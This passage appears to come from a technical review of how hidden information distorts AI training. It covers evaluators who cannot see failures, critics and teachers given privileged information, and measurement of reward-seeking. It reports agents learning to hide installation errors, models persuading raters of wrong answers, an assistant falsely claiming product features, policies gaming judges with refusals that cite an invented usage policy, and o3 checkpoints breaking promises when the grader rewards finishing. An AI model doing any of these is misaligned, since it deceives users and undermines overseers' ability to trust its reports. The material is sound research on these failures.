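| After installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return, p_H = 0.5 | Apparent return, p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
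| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

With p_H = 0.5, the agent learns to hide errors, and the evaluator overestimates that policy by 1.5. With p_H = 0.9, the agent learns to log normally.

The two ways of installing differ only when the installation fails. A visible failure gives a total of 1 − 5 = −4. A silent log looks like 1 − p_H(5 + r), the value of stopping minus the suspected loss. Hiding errors therefore pays as long as

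1 − p_H(5 + r) > −4, or p_H < 5/(5 + r)

When r = 1, hiding failures benefits the agent unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The threshold is 50% for r = 5 and 20% for r = 20. Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated evaluator's choices for a range of values, and the learned behaviour switched where the formula predicts.

More suspicion doesn't always help, though. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. Stopping after the drivers is then best, because it returns 1, while attempting the installation with normal logging returns −2.5 on average. But with p_H = 0.9, the evaluator estimates the return from stopping at −4.4, so training leads to overjustification: the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. A more trusting evaluator wouldn't fix this, because attempting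 the installation with errors hidden produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better than stopping. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion makes standard training find the best policy.

### Taking the evaluator's view into account

If the learning algorithm knew the belief matrix, it could look for a return function that explains the evaluator's choices given what the evaluator saw. Even unlimited comparisons may leave several candidates. Lang and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, the candidates differ from the true return function by the elements of

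ker B ∩ im Γ

The first set, ker B, contains every change to the returns that leaves the evaluator's expected returns the same, whatever the evaluator observes. The second, im Γ, contains every change that could come from changing the rewards of states. A change in both sets is a possible difference in what the evaluator wants that would never affect the evaluator's choices.

The CUDA example contains such a change. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the comparisons determine only the average of their rewards. A reward of 10 for each case then fits the data as well as 0 for normal logging and 20 for suppressing errors. An algorithm that learned the second pair of rewards would teach the agent to suppress errors.

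A second example has no such ambiguity. The agent installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. The default log records only errors, so it is silent after a success. A verbose log shows the success but annoys the evaluator. A silent log could again mean that the agent stopped. But the other logs determine the value of stopping, and that value, together with the evaluator's value for a silent log, determines the value of a quiet success.

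Lang and colleagues compared standard learning with a version that knew the belief matrix, with r = 1 throughout.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard learning | Learning with the belief matrix | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Normal logging | Stop | Stop |
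| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stop | Default logging | Default logging |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging |

Knowing the beliefs led to the best policy in three of four cases. It didn't help in the first, where the ambiguity remained. The second has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck. They also construct an example in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard training does.

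These experiments used a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The bigger obstacle is writing down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of states.

### Beliefs about a few features

Nobody who reads a log imagines every state the computer might have been in. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe an episode by features that matter to the evaluator, such as "CUDA works" or "the agent hid a failure". The true return and the evaluator's score are both weighted sums over features:

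G(τ) = Σ_f λ_f(τ) R_f

G_O(o) = Σ_f ε_f(o) R_f

Here λ_f(τ) is how strongly feature f is really present, ε_f(o) is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and R_f is how much the evaluator values it. This also covers an evaluator who sees everything but misjudges it, such as one who reads a whole mathematical proof and misses the mistake.

Suppose a hidden failure is worth −6. An evaluator who thinks a silent log has an even chance of hiding one scores the log at 0.5 × (−6) = −3. An algorithm that knows this belief can divide by 0.5 and recover −6. But if the evaluator never suspects a hidden failure, ε is zero for that feature in every log, and the scores contain no information about how bad a hidden failure is.

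Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the evaluator's scores determine the true return of every possible episode. This holds if the true features of every episode are a linear combination of the features the evaluator perceives in the observations. The observations don't have to come from the agent's own episodes, so a team could supply the missing value by showing an unsuspecting evaluator a single simulated log with the hidden failure clearly marked.

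In practice, nobody has a list of a person's features either. Lang and Forré prove that a different set of features works if the resulting model is complete and flexible enough to represent everything the true model could. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, in the hope that human concepts are linear functions of those representations. No experiments have tested this proposal so far.

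### Language models that mislead human evaluators

A language model also writes much of the evidence by which people judge it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The reward came from a reward model trained either on human judgments of such arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In the other task, the model wrote a program and earned the reward if the program passed its two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people checking programs mostly wrote a few simple tests.

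They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers the model gave before and after training. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program. The table shows percentages before and after training. The last column covers questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgments | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
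|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more often than chance. The trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly more time on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

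*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the original paper's training set-up. The code cut passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. In most cases the model being trained couldn't determine the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so a more persuasive argument was almost the only way to earn more reward. In the blog post's rerun of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

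The reviewers then repeated the version with the general reward. They switched to a model with a longer context window, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the grader. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

This doesn't prove that the missing text caused the original result. When the reviewers removed the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. The change of model or the added reasoning may therefore have mattered too, although the post's summary attributes the result entirely to the missing text. The reviewers also didn't repeat the human study or the other two versions. In the programming task, the code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs.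 According to ICLR Blogposts, Wen and colleagues consider the limited information a realistic part of the design, but their paper doesn't mention it.

The human measurements are still valid. People with access to the passage accepted more wrong answers after training, so a model can learn to persuade people from a grader that can't check the facts. But the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training teaches this when the model and the grader both have the information they need, and we shouldn't assume the effect would be the same size there. A team can check for the problem by reading the exact text the model and the grader receive and trying to answer the question from it.

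### Ratings after the consequences

An evaluator can't see some facts because they lie in the future. A customer who rates a shopping assistant right after the conversation doesn't know whether the television will have the promised resolution. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for the rating.

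When the evaluator rates a reply immediately, it has to predict the outcome, and the assistant's reply can distort that prediction. If the rating instead follows a simulation, a separate world model supplies the outcome of the customer's decision. That model may contain errors, but the reply can't influence them as long as the world model doesn't receive the conversation.

In the main experiment, the assistant could see the features of three products and the customer couldn't. Language models played the customer and the evaluator during training. Utility was −1 if the customer bought a product that didn't meet their requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, for a maximum of 1. When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while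 utility fell below zero. In one case, a customer needed 8K resolution, which none of the products had. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said that two of them had it, while the version trained on hindsight correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested both versions with 200 people. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

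| Training feedback | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating in hindsight (1–5) | Utility | Buyers' regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The two assistants' immediate ratings hardly differ, so a team that collected only those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the second assistant. The first assistant's immediate ratings also had no significant correlation with utility.

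The method works well here because a table of product features shows whether the customer got what they needed. There is no such table for the long-term effects of a software design or a piece of personal advice. In the human study, people learned nothing new if they didn't buy anything, so that kind of feedback wouldn't correct an assistant that talked customers out of good purchases. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to do something similar when a filter stopped it from lying.

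Hindsight also seems to conflict with MONA, since in the loan experiment, approval based on simulated outcomes brought back the hidden coding. Liang and colleagues' method keeps the assistant from influencing the product's features in the simulation, but the customer's decision still depends on what the assistant says. The method is therefore safest where a fact outside the conversation, such as the television's resolution, largely determines how good the outcome is.

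### Raters with different information

In the cases so far, the evaluator lacked information, but the learning algorithm may also lack information about the evaluators. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' college-grant example, pooling comparisons from evaluators whose differences were hidden from the algorithm led to a ranking by Borda count. Raters can also differ in what they were able to check, and this difference can be hidden in the same way.

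Suppose a coding agent has only partly fixed a bug, and 60% of the raters read only its final message while 40% rerun the tests. The raters would score three possible messages as follows.

| Message | Readers (60%) | Testers (40%) | Mean | Borda count, first two messages | Borda count, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" (false) | 7 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Names the two failing tests | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
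| "There may still be problems" | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | – | 0.2 |

The precise message, which names the failing tests, clearly has the best mean score. But if the data contain only that message and the false one, the false one wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to rank it higher. If the data also include the vague message, which every rater ranks below the precise one, the reward model ranks the precise message first. The learned order of two messages therefore depends on which other messages the raters compared.

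In this case, a team doesn't need to infer the hidden type, because it knows which raters could run the tests. It can record this with each comparison and use only those raters' judgments of whether the claim is true.

### Judges that see more than the reader

A language model acting as judge can easily be given the whole prompt and answer, but it may still be unable to check everything in them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Policies trained with judges that scored answers directly soon exploited those judges, and the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Policies trained with judges that reasoned first kept scoring well with gpt-oss-120b, partly by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request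 supposedly violated, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which the models hadn't trained with. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, a small Llama model won about 90% of its comparisons with the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash. These judges had the full answer but apparently accepted its account of a policy that didn't exist.

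A judge may also have more information than the user. Many agents make dozens of tool calls before they write to the user, and the judge may read all of them. One conjecture is that this teaches models to write as if the user had read the tool calls too. In the date-format task, the agent might work out the right format from the log and then report, "Done, using the second option." A judge who has read the agent's reasoning knows what the second option was and gives the message a high score for clarity, even though the user doesn't know. If the judge also penalises length, leaving out the explanation raises the score further.

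The mechanism is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a direct test. Obscure final messages wouldn't be enough to confirm it, because they could result from length penalties alone, or from the model writing with the whole transcript in its context. A capable judge might also allow for what the user hasn't seen, especially if it is instructed to.

A good test would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks with the same judge. The judge would score one copy's clarity from the whole transcript and the other's from only what the user sees. People who had read only the final messages would then answer questions about what each copy did and what remained unfinished. A third copy could train with the judge seeing random fragments of the transcript, which might encourage the agent to make each part understandable on its own.

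Hiding the entire transcript from the judge would bring back the CUDA problem, because the judge could no longer check whether the final message was true. A team can instead call the judge twice, once with everything to check the facts and once with only the user's view to score clarity.

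## Giving the critic or teacher information the model lacks

During training, the critic, teacher and grader can receive information that the policy lacks, such as a simulated user's hidden goal, a reference answer or, in some cases, the finished rollout. The policy should receive only what it will have in use, or it will learn to rely on information that it won't have later. Giving a reference answer to the critic can make the update less noisy without changing what training rewards, whereas giving it to the teacher can change what the model learns to do.

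### How a better-informed critic reduces noise

Suppose an agent works on servers, half of them healthy and half faulty, and can't tell which kind it has. Careful work always scores 0.2 more than careless work, while the same work scores 0.8 more on a healthy server than on a faulty one. The agent is careful half the time. A critic given only the agent's observations predicts a score of 0.5 for every episode. A critic also given the server's condition predicts 0.9 for a healthy server and 0.1 for a faulty one.

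| Episode | Score | Advantage, ordinary critic | Advantage, informed critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy server, careful | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Healthy server, careless | 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Faulty server, careful | 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Faulty server, careless | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

With either critic, careful work has an average advantage of +0.1 and careless work −0.1. But with the ordinary critic, half the updates push in the wrong direction, and training needs many episodes to average them out.

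Privileged information z is safe in a baseline b if, once the history h is known, z doesn't depend on the model's next action a. For any fixed h and z, the baseline then contributes nothing to the expected gradient:

Σₐ π(a | h) b(h, z) ∇ log π(a | h) = b(h, z) ∇ Σₐ π(a | h) = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. A reference answer or a user's fixed goal meets the condition, but the rest of the same rollout and its reward don't. A critic that received the final reward would predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

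### Why the critic also needs the history

Some robotics researchers gave the critic the simulator's state instead of the history. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows that this can bias the update when the algorithm uses the critic's next estimate in place of later rewards.

The date-format task, with its two kinds of user, shows how. Suppose the model asks in 10% of episodes, which lowers its reward by 0.1, and then always gets the format right. Otherwise it picks day-first. Each step gets credit for its reward plus the change in the critic's estimate. Asking changes what the model knows but not what the user wants, so the estimate stays the same and asking always gets a credit of −0.1. The trained critic's estimate settles at 0.99 for day-first users and 0.09 for month-first users. Picking day-first without asking therefore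 gets +0.01 with day-first users and −0.09 with month-first users, or −0.02 on average. Because this is higher than −0.1, training makes the model ask less, even though asking gives an average reward of 0.9 and guessing gives 0.7. The benefit of asking is credited only to the next step, when the model answers correctly.

If the critic receives both history and state, its estimate rises to 1 after the user has answered. Asking then gets −0.1 + 1 − 0.99 = −0.09 with day-first users and +0.81 with month-first users. The average is +0.18, compared with −0.02 for guessing, so the model learns to ask. Baisero and Amato prove the general result:

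V(h) = E[ V(h, s) ], with s drawn from the belief given h

An accurate critic of this kind therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The state-only critic would also leave it unchanged if the algorithm subtracted V(s) from the full return, because the user's goal doesn't depend on the model's next action.

In experiments on eight navigation tasks, the state-only critic was competitive in only one. In the Heaven-Hell task, the agent had to visit a priest to find out which of two exits was the good one. The agent learned to do this only when trained with a critic that received both history and state.

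Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state helps mainly as a hint about the history, so that any state drawn from the belief would work as well as the true one. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the server example a randomly drawn state would often give a faulty server a baseline of 0.9, which adds noise.

Training teams rarely have the full state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to any signal that depends on the state, such as a few simulator variables or the action an expert would take, provided that the critic also receives the history. The paper also proposes a test to run before training, which checks whether a signal helps explain the part of the return that the history and action don't predict.

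Giving the critic more information doesn't always help in practice. In one synthetic task, the agent saw two of the state's five features, and the reward depended almost entirely on two others. The total return over training was about 106,000 with an ordinary critic, 123,000 when the critic also received the two relevant features, and 119,000 when it received all five. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs, but the critic with the full state also struggled to learn on a memory game.

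### SWEET-RL and a critic that ranks replies

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to conversations in which an agent must find out what to build. In one of its tasks, the agent gets a rough description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to ask a simulated collaborator about the details. The collaborator has the reference code. The agent succeeds if its function passes ten hidden tests.

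The critic is a language model that receives the conversation and the reference code, c. It scores the agent's reply a, which has L tokens, by

A(h, a, c) = (1/L) Σₗ log( π_critic(token l | h, c) / π_ref(token l | h, c) )

where each probability also depends on the earlier tokens of the reply. The critic learns from pairs of recorded conversations about the same task. Training raises the sum of its scores over the better conversation relative to the sum over the worse one. The agent then writes 16 possible replies at each turn, the critic ranks them, and DPO trains the agent to prefer replies from the top half to replies from the bottom half.

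The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 test tasks.

| Method | Functions that passed all tests (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22.4 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2 |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL without the reference code | 31.2 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 |

GPT-4o also scored 40.4%. Using the critic without the reference code was worse than using no critic. The method needs plenty of data, since with 3,000 recorded conversations it did worse than DPO applied to whole conversations.

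The unbiasedness results don't cover SWEET-RL, because its critic ranks actions instead of supplying a baseline. This matters when a lucky guess is possible. An informed critic that estimates rewards correctly ranks the day-first guess (1) above the question (0.9) when the user is day-first, and below it when the user is month-first. The guess therefore wins 70% of these comparisons, and training on the rankings favours it, although asking earns more on average. As in the college-grant example, the comparisons don't record the size of each preference. Lucky guesses are less likely when a function has many unstated details, which may be why SWEET-RL still produced gains here.

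### Two critics that see the answer

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, keep the critic as a pure baseline. They subtract its estimate from the final reward, so privileged information can change only the noise. They trained a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters on three kinds of task and gave the critic different information in each:

- **Short reasoning puzzles:** the correct answer.
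- **Predicting a program's input or output:** three other attempts at the same problem, with their rewards.
- **Sudoku, one cell per turn:** the solved grid.

The informed critic produced the highest reward in every setting. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where an ordinary critic did worse than comparing rollouts with their group's mean. To judge a half-filled grid, an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle itself. The solved grid given to the informed critic is much easier to use, although it contains no new information because the starting grid already determines it. The same is true of the current board that Yuan and Xie gave their puzzle-playing models.

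These results are rewards on the training tasks, from two or three runs per method, and they don't account for the extra computation a critic requires. In Sudoku, the runs with a critic used six eight-GPU machines, and the runs without a critic used four.

Venkatraman and colleagues propose mixing an unreliable critic's estimate with the mean reward of the other rollouts in the group. The mixture starts as the group mean alone and shifts towards the critic's estimate as the critic's predictions improve. This did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks they tried, but it didn't fully match the group mean alone on Sudoku.

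Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, also measured accuracy on new problems. Their method needs only one response per prompt and keeps the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards. In a small test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve. Giving the critic the reference answers made the training reward rise faster. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a competition outside the training data, also rose faster, but it peaked earlier and then began to fall.

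The test was deliberately small enough to overfit. Less noise lets a model fit its training problems sooner, whether or not it generalizes to other problems. When Qi and colleagues trained on about 40,300 problems, the reference answers sped up training and raised AIME accuracy. Full solutions helped modestly, though only 7,300 of the problems had them.

On open-ended prompts, where a judge scored responses against a written rubric, giving the critic the rubric improved its predictions of the reward but did not improve the trained model. A team should therefore measure the effect on new tasks rather than rely on the critic's accuracy.

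### Graders with reference solutions

Giving a grader privileged information changes the reward as well as the noise. This can improve the reward substantially if the grader couldn't otherwise recognise a correct answer. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, the reward models had to judge arguments about a passage they never received.

*Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model graders reference solutions or guidelines for each problem, which let weaker models rate the answers of stronger ones. The graders came close to human experts on Olympiad-level maths and did better than individual human raters on the Vibe-Eval benchmark. The experiments tested the graders' accuracy but not their effect on a model in training. A reference solution could lead a grader to reject a valid proof that takes a different route, and reinforcement learning would then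 discourage such proofs.

### Teachers that have seen the solution

A teacher uses privileged information more directly, by showing the model what to write. In on-policy self-distillation, the same model plays both roles. The student receives the problem x and writes an answer y. The teacher receives the problem and some extra context c, such as a worked solution or an error message from the student's attempt. It then computes how likely it would have been to write each possible next token at every point in the student's answer. Training minimises

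L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

and treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed targets. KL measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's.

This gives the student a target for every token, whereas GRPO gives it one score for the whole answer. The teacher can also use feedback on the finished answer, which a baseline can't. But the student learns to match the teacher rather than maximise the reward, and these goals can conflict.

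Suppose the teacher in the date-format task is given the user's format. Asking would then gain it nothing, so it gives the right format a probability of 0.98, the wrong format 0.01 and a question 0.01. The student isn't given the format. It minimises its average distance from the teacher by picking day-first 83% of the time, picking month-first 13% of the time and asking only 3% of the time. Its average reward is 0.65, but it could get 0.9 by asking.

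### When self-distillation harms reasoning

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises early results in which Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) was more accurate than GRPO on science questions, tool use and programming, and gave much shorter answers. When Kim and colleagues applied SDPO to maths, the answers also became shorter, but accuracy fell.

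Privileged information can change how a model writes. In one experiment on 100 hard problems, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 13,000 tokens per answer, including 183 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" that often express uncertainty. With a full solution in its context, it used 1,900 tokens and 9 such words.

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 800 correct answers of either kind. The table shows percent accuracy on four maths tests.

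| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Written without a solution | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Written with a solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

All the training answers were correct, so wrong answers can't have caused the drop. An answer written with the solution at hand can leave out the search and checking that a model without the solution still needs.

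On-policy training had a similar effect. When the teacher saw full solutions, SDPO lowered the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw only the final write-up of the solution, without the reasoning. It was larger when the teacher was updated along with the student, probably because each more confident student became the next teacher.

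To test the cause, Kim and colleagues penalised ten uncertainty words during GRPO, even in correct answers. Accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This supports their explanation, but the answers also became shorter, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of doing less of the reasoning that usually follows it.

The earlier successes may have depended on narrow tests. The chemistry questions came in only six main types, and the programming benchmark used the same 131 problems for training and testing. When Kim and colleagues trained on 128 maths problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, the shortening began to hurt even the training score.

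Later studies question whether the student learns much from the solutions. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues tested two methods on code, science, tool use and maths in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). The gains didn't consistently extend to new problems, and were largely explained by overfitting or the transfer of reasoning habits the model already had.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, removed the worked solution from the teacher. Teachers that saw only the problem often did as well as or better than those that also saw the solution. The largest gains came when a teacher in thinking mode, which writes out its reasoning first, trained a student that answered without a separate reasoning trace. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from how the teacher works rather than from its extra information. To attribute gains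 to the solution, a team needs to compare teachers with and without it.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds a stricter control, in which the teacher receives the solution to an unrelated problem. One of its five models, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse under every condition tested. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) proposes giving the teacher a structured outline of how to solve the problem instead of the full solution, which might leave more of the reasoning for the student to copy.

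### Taking one's own actions as evidence

Imitating a better-informed expert can also distort a model's beliefs. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained to predict recordings of the expert isn't given the prize's location, but it correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize.

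Now the model chooses a box itself, at random, because it has no information about where the prize is. If it treats its own choice as evidence of the prize's location, as it would the expert's, it assigns probability one to the box it picked, when the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which reveals nothing about the hidden state θ. Only the result o then counts as evidence:

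Own action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

Own action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

They tested both rules on a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model picks machine 3 and wins nothing. Under the first rule, the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, change by a factor of (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.75) = 2, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. Under the second rule, the factor is 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. In three sample games of twenty rounds, the model settled on the best machine once under the first rule and all three times under the second.

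For language models, the hidden state could be anything the writers of the training text knew but the text doesn't reveal. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined fast-food assistant that invents a menu item and then treats its own sentence as evidence that the item exists. The customer's corrections don't last. This is a possible mechanism for invented facts, but the example is not experimental evidence for it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the context contains good evidence about the hidden state.

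To train a model to use the second rule, they let it act and then have the expert give the action it would have taken in the same position. The model learns from the expert's action, but its own action stays in the history. Recordings of the expert aren't enough, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model chose differently. On-policy self-distillation is similar in that the informed teacher gives feedback on text the student wrote.

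This corrects the false belief but doesn't teach the model to look for missing information, because an expert who already has the information never needs to ask for it.

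## What the trained model infers about how it is graded

A model in training usually doesn't see the tests or the rubric that will determine its reward, so the grader's standards are part of the hidden state. The context still contains clues about them. A task that comes with a test file will probably be scored by running tests, while a short story will probably be scored by a judge that reads it. A model can learn to use such clues, just as Williams and colleagues' model learned to single out susceptible users.

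### Why guessing the grader's standards pays

Suppose a model trains on programming tasks with two kinds of grader. In 30% of episodes, a program grades the code only by running a few tests. In the other 70%, a reviewer reads the code. An honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time with either grader. A shortcut that works only on the tests earns 1 from the program and 0 from the reviewer.

If the context contains no clue about the grader, the shortcut earns 0.3 on average and an honest attempt earns 0.6, so training favours honest work. Suppose instead that the prompt includes a test file in 80% of the program-graded episodes and 10% of the reviewed ones. When there is a test file, the program grades the work 77% of the time, so the shortcut earns 0.77 on average and honest work still earns 0.6. When there isn't, the shortcut earns only 0.09. The best policy takes the shortcut when there is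 a test file and works honestly otherwise, which raises its average reward from 0.6 to 0.65.

This policy carries over badly to real use because the model can behave very differently depending on whether the context looks graded. A user whose project contains tests may get the shortcut, even though no program will score the result, while a user who asks for design advice gets honest help.

However, the calculation doesn't show what the model has learned. The model may have formed a fixed association between test files and shortcuts, or it may infer what the grader checks and act accordingly. Both policies earn the same reward in this example, and they differ only when the usual clue doesn't match the grader's standards, for instance when a prompt includes a test file but also mentions that a colleague will review the code.

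### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by changing what a model believes about its grader while keeping the task the same. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants approval to protect some other goal.

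The simplest test is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it expected the real graders to reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts written as though some claim were true. The documents described what graders and other parties prefer, but never showed an AI model acting on those preferences.

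Teaching a model a single belief gave misleading results. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was given documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership wanted to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that aims to help users might copy a grader's preference because it infers that users share it.

The solution was to set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f and that another party D prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers with feature f, the gap is

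R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further, the researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, replacing each R with log(R / (1 − R)).

The features were three Python style choices with no right answer: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and handling errors or stopping at them. The parties were an OpenAI grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU regulation. The regulation served as a control because a model has little reason to take it into account when writing code.

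To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader instead. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

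### The trend during o3's training

They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, with no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions, and gave them 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between users, leadership and the regulation changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints were only better at absorbing documents, these gaps should have grown too. The increase in the grader's gap was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but mixed on ordinary agentic coding and on coding tasks that involved a moral dilemma.

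The promise task, in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool and then finds that it can't finish the work without it, also provided a more serious test. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

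| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing (%) | Grader rewards honesty (%) | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewards honesty, however, made it keep its promise in most cases. This suggests that the late checkpoint already acted as if the grader rewarded finishing. In a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify a report, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

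This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint used its beliefs about the grader. A fixed habit of breaking promises, or of writing loops, would not reverse when only the documents about the grader and its rival are reversed. In terms of the programming example, the documents changed the model's estimate of which grader it faced, and its behaviour changed to match that estimate.

### Models trained to exploit tests

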